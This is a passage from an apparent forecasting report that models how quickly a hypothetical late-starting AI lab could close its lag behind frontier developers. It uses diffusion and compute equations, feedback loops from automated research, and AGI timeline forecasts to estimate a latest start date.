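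Restrictions on copying also set a lab back much more when the leaders keep advancing. In Gan's full model, halving diffusion increases the time needed to catch a halted leader from 12 months to 14.9. For the invented lab, which is chasing leaders that keep advancing, the same change doubles the resting lag from two months to four, so the lab never meets the limit. If the leaders halted completely, the lab could cut its gap from eight months of frontier progress to three in about three and a half months.

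### Estimating the inputs from successive releases

The simplest way to estimate *r* is to divide the follower's rate of progress by the frontier's. On scaling01's trend lines, Moonshot gains 13.8 ECI points a year and Z.ai gains 16.2, while Epoch AI estimates that the frontier gains 14. That makes *r* 0.99 for Moonshot and 1.16 for Z.ai. If *r* stayed at 1.16, a lab would need 32 months to get from eight months behind the frontier to three. At 0.99, it would slowly fall further behind.

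The lags of Moonshot's successive models gave a higher figure, about 1.2. The forecaster should use both values as a range, as with the lag.

To separate *a* from *δ*, a forecaster needs the follower's speed at two or more different lags. In the model, with *a* expressed as a share of the leaders' pace, relative speed is *a* + *δL*. It therefore forms a straight line when plotted against the lag, with *δ* as its slope. Moonshot's four lags were 7.3, 6.3, 5.8 and 5.3 months, just under three months apart on average:

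- Between the first two models, the relative speed was 1.36 at an average lag of 6.8 months.
- Between the last two, it was 1.18 at an average lag of 5.55 months.
- The slope is (1.36 − 1.18) / (6.8 − 5.55), so *δ* is about 0.145 a month.
- Moonshot's own research then runs at about 38% of the leaders' pace, and its resting lag is 4.3 months.

The value of *δ* is very close to the one from the AI Futures Project's judgements, but the data are too noisy for the match to confirm it. If the second lag had been 6.55 months instead of 6.3, *δ* would have been about 0.07 and the resting lag 2.8 months, within the invented lab's limit. That difference of a quarter of a month corresponds to only 0.3 ECI points, while the 90% interval around Kimi K3's preliminary score is more than four points wide.

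Pooling data from many labs reduces the noise. Raman and colleagues studied 12 developers on Arena. In each category, such as coding or mathematics, they compared how much each new release improved with how far the developer had previously trailed its best rival. A gap 10 points larger was associated with 4.8 points more improvement. Their regression estimates each developer's usual improvement in each category, which corresponds to *a*, and the coefficient of 0.48 corresponds to *δ*.

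That coefficient is per release, so its monthly value depends on how often a lab releases models. If each release closes 48% of the gap, *δ* is 0.22 a month for a lab that releases a model every three months and 0.13 for one that releases every five. Statistical error alone gives the 0.22 estimate a range of about 0.10 to 0.41.

Arena ratings also measure what voters prefer, not general capability, and a lab can fix an unusually weak category without gaining on the leaders overall. Raman and colleagues make no causal claim. Random error can produce a similar pattern, because a model that scores unusually badly tends to be followed by one that scores better, but Raman and colleagues tested for this and concluded that random error alone probably doesn't explain the result.

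The invented lab can't estimate its own *a* and *δ* until it has released three models, about six months after the first. Until then, its backers have to use a range from other labs, and a reasonable one is the *δ* of 0.07 to 0.24 implied by the AI Futures Project's leads. With a resting lag of two months, the catch-up time is between about 7.5 and 24.5 months. This range understates the uncertainty because it holds the resting lag fixed, which requires the lab's own research to run at 85% of the leaders' pace if *δ* is 0.07 but only 53% if *δ* is 0.24.

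### Where the model fails

New methods arrive suddenly, while the model assumes smooth progress. A lab that missed reasoning models and continued at 6 ECI points a year, the pace Epoch AI found for models without reasoning, would fall almost seven months further behind in a year. Meta and Mistral lost nearly that much. A follower that copies a new method can also jump forward, as DeepSeek did with R1. Its lag will then change in steps, and a forecaster who fits *δ* to a single step will get a misleading value.

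Gan's model also has only one leader, but whichever lab is ahead sets the frontier, and scaling01 finds that the leaders are improving at very different rates. OpenAI gains 14.3 points a year and Anthropic 18.1, or 25 if the estimate for Claude Mythos Preview is included. If Anthropic stayed ahead and kept up even the lower rate, the frontier would soon move faster than its long-run average. But a newcomer can learn from several leaders at once, and from other followers. Raman and colleagues found that the number of developers within 100 points of Arena's leader grew 2.4-fold between July 2024 and September 2026, so diffusion may be faster than an estimate based on one leader and one follower suggests.

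The follower's research speeds up as its compute grows. In the full version of Gan's model, compute doubles every six months, and he calculates how long the follower needs to catch up if both sides pause and it then secretly resumes. It needs 12 months if it resumes immediately, 8.6 months if it waits a year and 5.7 months if it waits two years, even though the gap is the same each time.

If the leaders keep working, catching up depends on whether the newcomer's compute grows as fast as theirs. The frontier has risen at a steady 14 points a year while OpenAI's spending on compute has tripled annually, so a fixed amount of compute probably produces less progress each year. By Gan's rule, a lab that began at 74% of the leaders' pace and kept the same cluster would fall to about 42% a year later, and its resting lag would rise from two months to 4.4. To stay on course for three months, the hypothetical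 lab would have to expand its compute nearly as fast as the leaders do, in addition to the elevenfold increase in its share. The calculation becomes harder if the leaders' own models speed up their research.

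## Judging whether the leaders' advantage compounds

The invented lab needs 13.5 months to catch up, assuming the leaders' pace doesn't depend on how far ahead they are. A lead compounds when being ahead makes a lab faster, which puts it further ahead. Three feedback loops could cause this: a lab's AI systems speed up its AI research, customers' use of its models yields training data, and its revenue buys more compute.

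A small change to Gan's equation shows how strong a loop has to be for the leaders' advantage to compound. Diffusion closes a fraction *δ* of the capability gap each month. Suppose a loop also adds a fraction *s* of the gap to the leader's monthly progress. The gap then closes at the rate *δ* − *s*, and it grows without limit if *s* is larger than *δ*. With *δ* at 0.132, the leader's pace would have to rise by more than 13% for every month of progress by which it leads. A much weaker loop would still hurt the invented lab, which would never get within three months of the leaders if their pace rose by 6% per month of lead.

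### How much of the research AI already does

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on automated research. It rates its work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. At this level, which Anthropic calls "leads", the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at or above AL3, the level at which AI can do large parts of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5.

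Anthropic compiled the index from its own records, including Slack messages. A high figure helps it sell Claude to programmers and supports its call that week for slower AI development, which it based partly on automated research. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', so others may soon be able to check its figures.

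A share of the work is not a gain in speed. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall gain when only a share *p* of a job becomes *k* times as fast:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*k*)

If Claude instantly did the 26% of the work that it leads and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. If instead that 26% went five times as fast, the 64% on which Claude collaborates went 1.5 times as fast, and the other 10% didn't change, research would go 1.7 times as fast. The index is consistent with either case because it doesn't measure *k*.

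Claude now writes 80% of Anthropic's code, and human review of that code has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Experiments also limit how much AI can speed up development, because a run takes just as long when a model designed it.

METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled is more direct evidence of acceleration, but it doesn't separate the effect of automation from the effect of extra chips and staff. The forecaster can conclude that AI is speeding up research at the leading labs, but can't tell by how much.

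The same tools can also help a follower. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test fifteen months later. A late starter has a lot of known work to reproduce, so this kind of automation should speed up copying as well as discovery. It still takes compute, though. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and few new labs could afford that many.

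### Customer data and revenue

When customers reject or correct a model's answers, they show its developer where it fails. If the developer trains on this information, the model improves and attracts more customers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, accounts for 4.5% of public commits (saved changes to code) on the code-hosting site GitHub, or 2.6 million a week, according to The Next Web. That figure measures how much people use the tool, and is little evidence of how much Claude improves as a result. Rivals can also read public commits, so they can get some of the same benefit.

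*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, found no empirical basis for estimating how much a model learns from use. Rankings offer some indirect evidence. In Arena's ratings for March 2026, reported in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, Anthropic led with 1,503 points, followed by xAI with 1,495, Google with 1,494 and OpenAI with 1,481. The 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means that voters prefer Anthropic's answer about 53% of the time. xAI ranked second although it had released its first model only in November 2023, so the older labs' years of customer data had not stopped it from competing with them.

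In the same ratings, the best closed model's lead over the best open one widened from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026, which could be a sign that the leaders' advantage compounds. Customer data could be one cause, but so could compute. The ratings also predate Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.

The revenue loop is easier to see. Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, while its spending on compute grows about fourfold. If both rates continued, the share of the compute bill covered by revenue would grow 2.5-fold each year. That growth may well slow down, and Anthropic benefits when investors expect it to last. But the leaders can increasingly pay for compute with revenue, while a newcomer has to raise the money from investors. The invented lab's first cluster would cost about $5 billion a year to rent, and the elevenfold increase it needs would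 bring that to $55 billion.

Diminishing returns to research compute and the need to use compute to earn revenue both weaken this loop. Under the compute rule in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a lab that doubles its research compute gains only about 41% in pace. In the paper's baseline, labs put half of their compute into capability research and 5% into safety, which leaves 45% for customers.

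The loop also depends on how strongly customers reward the lab that is ahead. In Gan's model, labs compete for a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. By the same formula, a lab three months behind two tied leaders would have a 29% chance of winning, and a lab eight months behind them would have 22%. If all three were tied, each would have 33%. Gan chose the strength of this effect to match an assumed level of research spending, so sales data could show that it is much stronger or weaker.

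### Leads in ideas and leads in time

The debate over whether fast progress makes a leader impossible to catch predates these figures. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) assumed that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but move 10 to 100 times as fast. He judged that a country 30 years ahead of all others in the industrial era could have conquered the world, so at the faster pace a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough. He put the chance that a single AI project would gain enough power to do this at 30% or more.

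In this argument, the leader can use its own secret discoveries as well as the public ones available to every project, so it discovers slightly more than its nearest rival. The gap between them widens even if the rest of the world together discovers far more than the leader. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only a little as research sped up, because people and institutions would stay much the same. He pointed to the Soviet atomic bomb, which came four years after the American one despite Soviet spying.

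He compared a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years in the industrial era, which is too high. At 10 to 100 times the speed, six months corresponds to 5 to 50 years, and only the upper part of that range reaches the 30 years his argument requires.

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake himself. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart get further apart in metres as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. If 90% of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars, representing discoveries that everyone can use, the lead in seconds shrinks sharply.

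He concluded that a leader contributing only a small part of general progress would struggle to keep its lead. But he thought a company doing 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage.

An invented follower that starts six months behind shows how much depends on who speeds up:

- If everyone's pace rises fivefold, the follower does six months of work at the old pace in 6/5 = 1.2 months.
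- If only the leader speeds up, to three times its old pace for four months, it makes 12 months of progress while the follower makes four. The follower then has 6 + 12 − 4 = 14 months of work at the old pace to make up.

In the second case, the measured lag would not change at first. When the four months end, the follower is where the leader was six months earlier, so its lag is still six months. The lag starts to grow two months later, when the follower reaches the point at which the leader sped up, and it takes another year to reach 14 months. The gap in capability scores, however, starts to widen immediately. If the old pace was 14 ECI points a year, the gap grows from 7 points to about 16 in those four months. A forecaster who suspects a private acceleration should therefore watch the score gap as well as the lag.

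The lag falls to 1.2 months only if copying also becomes five times as fast. In Gan's equation, if both labs' own research speeds up fivefold but *δ* stays the same, the lag still settles at six months, and the gap in score becomes five times as large. A lag of 1.2 months is also shorter than a three-month pre-training run, so the follower would have to train its models much faster too. A general acceleration would probably shorten lags, but by less than a factor of five.

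Copying also reduces how far a follower falls behind when only the leader speeds up for a while. With *δ* at 0.132, a follower that normally settles six months behind has about 12 months of work to make up after the leader's four fast months, compared with 14 without copying. A year after the leader returns to its old pace, the gap is down to about seven months. If the leader stays faster, the follower never recovers that ground.

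So the invented lab's prospects depend on how much it can share in any lasting speed-up the leaders get. Its own research runs at 74% of the leaders' pace, and it has to stay above about 60% to get within three months of them. If the leaders double their pace, for example, the lab must make its own research at least 1.64 times as fast, a 64% increase compared with the leaders' 100%.

| Leaders' new pace | Share of their gain the lab needs |
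|---|---|
| 1.2 times the old one | none |
| 1.4 times | 37% |
| 2 times | 64% |
| 5 times | 78% |

A new lab can get part of the gain by paying for the leaders' models, as long as the leaders sell their best ones. So far followers seem to have shared most of the gain, because the established followers' lags in months have not clearly grown even though the frontier's rate of progress rose from 14 points a year to about 20. But if the leaders have recently accelerated in private, those lags would not show it yet.

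### RAND's model of lasting dominance

Sytsma asks when a lead fades and when it becomes permanent. His model, which RAND published in February 2026, has a leading and a following economy instead of two labs. It tracks three gaps between them, all in logarithms: technology (*x*), deployment, or how widely each economy uses AI (*z*), and hardware (*h*). A fourth gap, in capital, matters when investment responds slowly. Once the leader's initial head start has ended, the gaps change as follows:

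- change in *x* = *λₓx* + *β* × (the smaller of *z* and *h*)
- change in *z* = *ρx* + *λ_z z* − *τ* × (any excess of *z* over *h*)
- change in *h* = *μy* + *λₕh*

Here *y* is the income gap, and each *λ* is the rate at which a gap grows by itself, or fades if *λ* is negative. Automated research can make *λₓ* positive. The data loop depends on *β*, the learning that comes from use, and *ρ*, the extra use that better technology brings. The revenue loop depends on *μ*, the hardware that extra income buys. The term with *τ* slows deployment when hardware is short.

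The model has two regimes. In one, the economies converge and the head start fades. In the other, the lead reinforces itself until the follower can no longer catch up. When hardware is plentiful, the economies converge only if

*λₓ* + *λ_z* < 0 and *λₓλ_z* > *βρ*

In words, the gaps must fade by themselves faster than technology and deployment feed each other. When hardware is short and investment responds quickly, hardware takes the place of deployment, and the conditions become

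*λₓ* + *λₕ* + *μ* < 0 and *λₓ*(*λₕ* + *μ*) > *βμ*

In one of Sytsma's examples, all three *λ* are −0.15 a year, *β* is 0.2, *ρ* is 0.4 and *μ* is 0.05. With plentiful hardware, 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 is less than 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so the lead grows. With scarce hardware, 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015 is more than 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, so the lead fades. The shortage helps the follower because the leader can't deploy everything it has developed. But if the leader reinvests twice as much (*μ* = 0.10), the first product falls to 0.0075 and the second rises to 0.02, so the lead grows despite the shortage.

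Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with random parameter values. The lead reinforced itself in about 80% of them, and in 39% to 62%, depending on the scenario, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the ranges he sampled. He drew *λₓ* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and technology reinforces its own lead when *λₓ* is positive. Five-eighths of the draws were therefore self-reinforcing from the start, and none of those met the conditions for convergence. Slightly more than half of the others converged.

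The upper limit of 0.50 depends on three judgements: that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of software progress counts towards technology, and that a quarter of the leader's gain remains after copying. Software now improves by 1.4 a year in logarithms, and progress four times as fast would add three times that rate, so the calculation is 1.4 × 3 × 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.53.

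The simulations are more useful for comparing the loops. Of the 2,024 runs that reached the hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive *λₓ*. In 80 of the other 82, the leader reached that gap by turning income into hardware, and in the remaining two it did so through the data loop alone. The length of the head start mattered less than the feedback. Extending the head start from 3 to 24 months hardly changed how often the economies converged, though when investment was quick it raised the share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap from 46% to 62%.

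Leads between labs should compound less easily than leads between Sytsma's economies. In his model, a technology gap fades at a rate of at most 0.30 a year, while the *δ* of 0.132 a month used for the invented lab equals about 1.6 a year. At that rate, the lead in the example above would fade even with plentiful hardware, because 1.6 × 0.15 is 0.24, three times the 0.08 threshold. Gaps between labs fade this fast only while labs sell their models, publish some of their methods and lose staff to competitors.

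Sytsma finds that a follower gains most by acting early, though he presents this as a warning and recommends no particular policy. He tested policies that a follower might adopt once the leader's income was five times its own. A medium-strength package that restricted the leader's chips and slowed its research prevented the hundredfold gap in 68% of runs without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 6% of runs with it. In the runs with self-reinforcing technology, the strongest package worked about 25% of the time if the follower began early and 12% if it waited for the fivefold gap. He concludes that timing matters more than intensity. This is less clear in the runs without self-reinforcing technology, where the strongest package did about equally well over a range of early start dates and prevented 93% of hundredfold gaps even when the follower waited for the fivefold gap.

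These policies hold back the leader, and Sytsma didn't test what happens if the follower starts its own project sooner. But his equations suggest how the technology gap could change while the follower waits. With no intervention, it grows 65% in a year at the top of his range and shrinks 26% at the bottom. An early start is therefore worth most to a lab whose backers believe that automated research will stay private.

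### When to raise the catch-up estimate

Outsiders can watch for the loops' effects but can't measure the loops directly. The table changes one input at a time in the invented lab's calculation. The lab starts eight months behind, wants to be within three months, and would normally settle two months behind.

| Observation | Months to catch up |
|---|---|
| No change | 13.5 |
| Followers' lag on private tests grows by 10% | 16.5 |
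| Followers' lag on private tests grows by 25% | 22.5 |
| Leaders hold models back two weeks longer than now | 19 |
| Leaders hold models back a month longer than now | never |
| Lab has 45% of the leaders' research compute instead of 54% | 18 |
| Lab has 40% of it | 24 |
| Leaders' research becomes 10% faster and the lab gains nothing | 18.5 |

*Lags on private tests.* Because labs train for public tests, the forecaster should measure how far established followers lag behind the leaders on the same private tests at two dates. If the lag grows from eight months to ten, it has risen by 25%. The table counts this as slower copying, which lengthens the catch-up because the lab gains less each month and settles further behind. If the lag shrinks by 10% instead, the catch-up estimate falls to about 11 months.

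*Models kept for internal use.* A follower can't copy a model while the leaders keep it hidden. If they hold their models back a month longer, the lab settles a month further behind their internal frontier. Its lag would then shrink toward three months but never fall below that. These two rows therefore count from internal use. The forecaster can look for longer gaps between a model's first reported internal use and its release, or for more models available only to selected partners.

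*Compute shares.* By Gan's rule, a lab's research pace relative to the leaders is proportional to the square root of its share of their compute. As that share falls, the estimate therefore rises slowly at first and then steeply, and below about 36% the lab can't reach its limit. A change in shares shows up in chip orders and data centre capacity many months before it affects any model's score, so this is the earliest warning of the three.

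A single release can shift any of these figures, so the central estimate should change only if a shift lasts through at least two rounds of new models. The evidence so far supports keeping that estimate at 13.5 months, with a slow case of 18.5 months to allow for modest private acceleration by the leaders. In the slow case, with a 15-month build, the lab becomes competitive in mid-October 2029, five months later than in the central case.

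The observations can also share a cause. If leaders keep a strong model to themselves and use it to speed up their research, the lags on private tests will eventually grow for the same reason, and the forecaster should count only the largest adjustment. When the causes are separate, the combined delay is longer than the sum of the individual delays. A 10% longer lag adds 3 months and a fall in compute share to 45% adds 4.5 months, but a lab that faces both needs about 25 months, which is 11.5 more than it needed before either change.

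## Turning the estimates into a latest start date

If the hypothetical lab receives its money on 1 January 2027, it should come within three months of the frontier around the middle of 2029. Its backers need to compare that date with a forecast of when AGI will arrive, and recent forecasts range from 2027 to 2050.

### What forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project, which publishes some of the most detailed forecasts, brought its dates forward three times in 2026. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). A company has an Automated Coder once it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give up AI for coding.

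In August the AI Futures Project described a simple way to reach such a date. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast as they would be without it, a gain of 1. He assumed that this gain doubles every five months and that an Automated Coder corresponds to 20 times the unaided speed, a gain of 19:

log₂(19 ÷ 1) × 5 months = about 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. This date depends heavily on the doubling time. Surveys of Anthropic's employees, corrected for one unusually strong model, suggest 3.5 months, which would make it November 2027.

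Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) went further in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They forecast that 2027 will probably bring a Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. This is a more demanding milestone than an AGI that only matches skilled people.

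Their main reason was METR's investigation of Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the 11-week investigation found that Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had been improving by about 15 points a year on an internal index and were now improving by about 29. That is 1.9 times the old pace, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speedup, and 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the group had put the chance of this by November below 4%, even in its most aggressive forecast.

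The 80% is a guess, and the 1.9 depends on how METR estimates the difficulty of the test questions. Other assumptions give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean that little had changed. thezvi reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it. In a later post, *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

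Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is much more sceptical. He uses records from inside OpenAI and Google, which show that AI completes far shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks imply. The length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success also grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicted. Naam has little data from Anthropic, while METR studied only Anthropic, so both could be right about the companies they examined. But AGI has to do real work, so there is good reason to take the slower forecasts seriously.

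Other published dates refer to other events. Lee (2026) notes in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that an investor's annual State of AI Report predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research considered this unlikely in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields | by early 2027 |
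| State of AI Report | AGI, undefined | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November | Superhuman AI Researcher | probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| OpenAI | automated AI researcher | target of March 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, April | Automated Coder | mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| Metaculus, a forecasting site, July | "weakly general AI", which passes set language, exam and video-game tests | August 2028 |
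| Metaculus, July | first general AI system, with some robotic skill | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | AI that beats top-10% professionals at 90% of non-physical work, at up to five times the human cost | 2050 (median, if before 2100) |

Recent experience favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that most had been too slow. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd had forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of the year, but the best model had scored 94% by September. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, since what they promised within six months took six to 18 months.

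This record mostly covers benchmarks and revenue, though. Most forecasters also correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or GDP by now. A forecaster who greatly underestimated how fast test scores would rise can therefore still be right that AI will take a long time to do most people's jobs.

### Why the dates can't be averaged

The average of 2027 and 2050, about 2038, isn't a forecast of any milestone, because the two dates are for different ones. An Automated Coder only has to replace programmers, while the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI has to beat strong professionals at nearly all desk work. Croxton (2026), in the news report *‘I was seriously wrong’*, writes that experts think a further milestone, superintelligent AI, may arrive as soon as 2027.

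The forecasts also make different assumptions. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development. In *AI #197*, thezvi reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has just published a second essay calling for such a slowdown. If it happens, AGI will arrive later than these dates, even if the forecasters are right about the technology.

The panel gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and its median of 2050 assumes that it does. The panel's estimates therefore imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), and without that assumption the median would be later. OpenAI's March 2028 date is a target, which the company could miss.

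To combine these views, a forecaster should first convert them to forecasts of the same event. An Automated Coder, for instance, would arrive before AGI, because building AGI with its help would still take time. In August, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project allowed for unforeseen bottlenecks by setting a minimum of six months between an Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI in a quarter of his simulations.

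The forecaster can then average the *chances* for a given date. Suppose one group sees a 62% chance that AGI will exist by 1 June 2029 and another sees 6%. If both deserve equal trust, the combined chance is 34%.

### Subtracting the lead time

The calculation itself is short:

latest start = expected date of AGI − lead time

The invented lab's central lead time is 29 months. It had to start by February 2026 to meet a mid-2028 deadline, and it must start by February 2028 to meet one in mid-2030. The table also includes a fast and a slow lead time.

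| AGI arrives | Start with a 19-month lead time | 29 months | 44 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2028 | June 2026 | August 2025 | May 2024 |
| 1 July 2028 | December 2026 | February 2026 | November 2024 |
| 1 July 2030 | December 2028 | February 2028 | November 2026 |
| 1 October 2032 | March 2031 | May 2030 | February 2029 |
| 1 July 2050 | December 2048 | February 2048 | November 2046 |

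A lab that starts in January 2027 would miss the first two deadlines, even with the fast lead time. If AGI arrives in 2032 or later, the lab could wait two years and still finish in time with the slow lead time.

A lab that starts exactly on the latest date has only about even odds of being in time, assuming it becomes competitive at all, because the date is calculated from middle estimates. If the middle estimate for AGI is July 2030, AGI is as likely to come before that month as after it. The lab is also as likely to need more than 29 months as less.

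A lab that wants better odds of being in time has to start earlier. If the estimates for the date of AGI and the lead time are independent and follow bell curves, with standard deviations of 24 and 12 months, the standard deviation of their difference is √(24² + 12²), or 26.8 months. For an 80% chance of being in time, the lab has to start 0.84 × 26.8 = 22.6 months before the date found by subtraction. With AGI forecast for mid-2030, that moves the start from February 2028 to March 2026.

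### The chance of being in time

The full calculation allows for several lead times and for the possibility that the lab never succeeds. For a start on 1 January 2027:

1. Choose a few lead times and weight them. The fast case here is 19 months, from the nine-month build and ten months of catching up. The slow case is the 44 months that Moonshot took.
2. For each one, estimate the chance that AGI has not arrived by then.
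3. Multiply each chance by its weight and add the results.
4. Multiply the sum by the chance that the lab ever becomes competitive.

The weights and chances in the table are illustrative.

| Lead time | Lab is competitive | Weight | Chance of no AGI yet, early case | Late case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 months | August 2028 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| 29 months | June 2029 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| 44 months | September 2030 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.90 |

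In the early case the sum is 0.25 × 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.38 + 0.25 × 0.26 = 0.375, or about 38%. In the late case it is about 94%. If the lab has a 40% chance of ever becoming competitive, its overall chance is about 15% in the early case and 37% in the late case.

Of the eleven late starters examined above, 45% had come within three months of the frontier. Using that figure instead of the 40% gives overall chances of 17% and 42%. Using the rougher figure of one in ten, which also counts dozens of little-known labs, lowers them to about 4% and 9%. The lab's chance of ever becoming competitive therefore matters about as much as the date of AGI, and the available evidence on it is worse.

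The early case is also more favorable to the lab than the newest forecasts. It puts the chance of AGI by August 2028 at 52%, whereas Lifland and colleagues give about the same chance of a stronger system seven months earlier. If the chances of no AGI yet were 0.35, 0.25 and 0.15 instead, the lab would be in time in 25% of cases, and its overall chance would be 10%.

Kannegieter (2024) warned in *AI Timelines and National Security* that leaders who expect the race to end within a few years could justify almost anything to win it. The calculations above give little reason to panic. Each month of delay lowers the lab's overall chance by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points in the early case and by about 0.1 in the late case, so backers can reasonably take a month to check a lease or interview a chief scientist.

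### Early AGI and fast leaders

The calculation treats the date of AGI and the lab's lead time as unrelated, but AGI is most likely to come early if the leading labs move fast, and the catch-up calculation showed that fast leaders are harder to catch. So if AGI comes early, the lab needs a longer lead time than the calculation assumes, even though it has less time available.

For example, suppose the early and late cases are equally likely. In the early case, the weights of the three lead times become 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and the chance of ever becoming competitive falls to 20%. In the late case, the weights become 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and the chance rises to 60%. The averages across the two cases are the same as before.

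| Overall chance of being in time | AGI early | AGI late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time unrelated to AGI date | 15% | 37% | 26% |
| Lead time longer when AGI is early | 7% | 57% | 32% |

The lab's chance halves in the early case and rises by half in the late one. The average goes up because more of the lab's successes now fall in the late case, where it has time to benefit from them. This helps an investor who cares only about the average return, but a founder who wants a safe design ready before someone else builds AGI early should plan with the 7%.

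The link also makes the safe start date earlier. In the bell-curve example, a correlation of −0.5 between the date of AGI and the lead time raises the margin needed for an 80% chance from 22.6 to 26.7 months. This moves the latest start date for AGI in mid-2030 from March 2026 to November 2025.

The strength of the link depends on whether followers also speed up when the leaders do. If the same AI tools speed up the newcomer's research, the true chances are closer to the first row of the table. A deliberate slowdown would help the newcomer in two ways, by delaying AGI and by making the leaders easier to catch, unless the newcomer had to slow down as well.

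### What a project can change

A lab has some control over its own lead time, though not over when AGI arrives. Nobody has measured how many months each way of shortening the lead time saves, so the figures here come from the invented lab's schedule and the catch-up formula.

| Change | Months saved |
|---|---|
| Rent compute instead of building on open land | about 10 |
| Take over a running cluster and a complete team | up to 3 |
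| Raise the lab's own research from 74% to 80% of the leaders' pace | about 2.5 |
| Start from an open-weight model | about 4, some of it only borrowed |
| Aim to be six months behind instead of three | about 10.5 |

The central schedule already assumes that the lab rents, so the ten months are mainly a delay it would face if it didn't rent, rather than a further saving. Taking over a running cluster saves time only if the team is ready as early as the cluster is.

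Even a lab that buys a team may wait more than a year for its first large model. Microsoft introduced its own first large model 17 months after hiring most of Inflection's staff, though it could use OpenAI's models in the meantime and so was probably in less of a hurry than the invented lab would be. A strong team may save more time later, by speeding up research while the lab catches up.

With an open-weight model, the lab can skip three months of pre-training and perhaps a month of experiments, and release its first model after 11 months instead of 15. But the frontier keeps moving while the lab works. If the open model is five months behind when the lab adopts it and the remaining work takes five months, the lab would release a model ten months behind the frontier, and its own training would have to recover two months to reduce that gap to eight. The lab also still has to learn to pre-train,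 or it will depend on another company for every new base model and is unlikely to stay ahead of that company's other users for long. State projects may not have this option, as Naver Cloud found in South Korea's contest.

The narrower aim saves so much time because the invented lab needs about three months to go from eight months behind to six, but another ten and a half to go from six to three. If being six months behind is enough, the lab would have a lead time of 18 months and reach its goal in July 2028. If it only needs a model for a fixed purpose, it can stop after the 15-month build.

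These savings overlap, so a lab can't simply add them up. For example, a better team saves little catch-up time for a lab that only wants to be six months behind.

Money is also sometimes better spent on making the lab more likely to succeed than on making it faster. Cutting its lead time from 29 months to 19 would raise its overall chance by four percentage points in the early case and by less than one in the late case. Raising its chance of ever becoming competitive from 40% to 50% would add four points in the early case and nine in the late case. Unless its backers are sure that AGI is close, they should therefore reject any shortcut that noticeably lowers the chance of success, such as building training software in a hurry.

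### Recording the forecast

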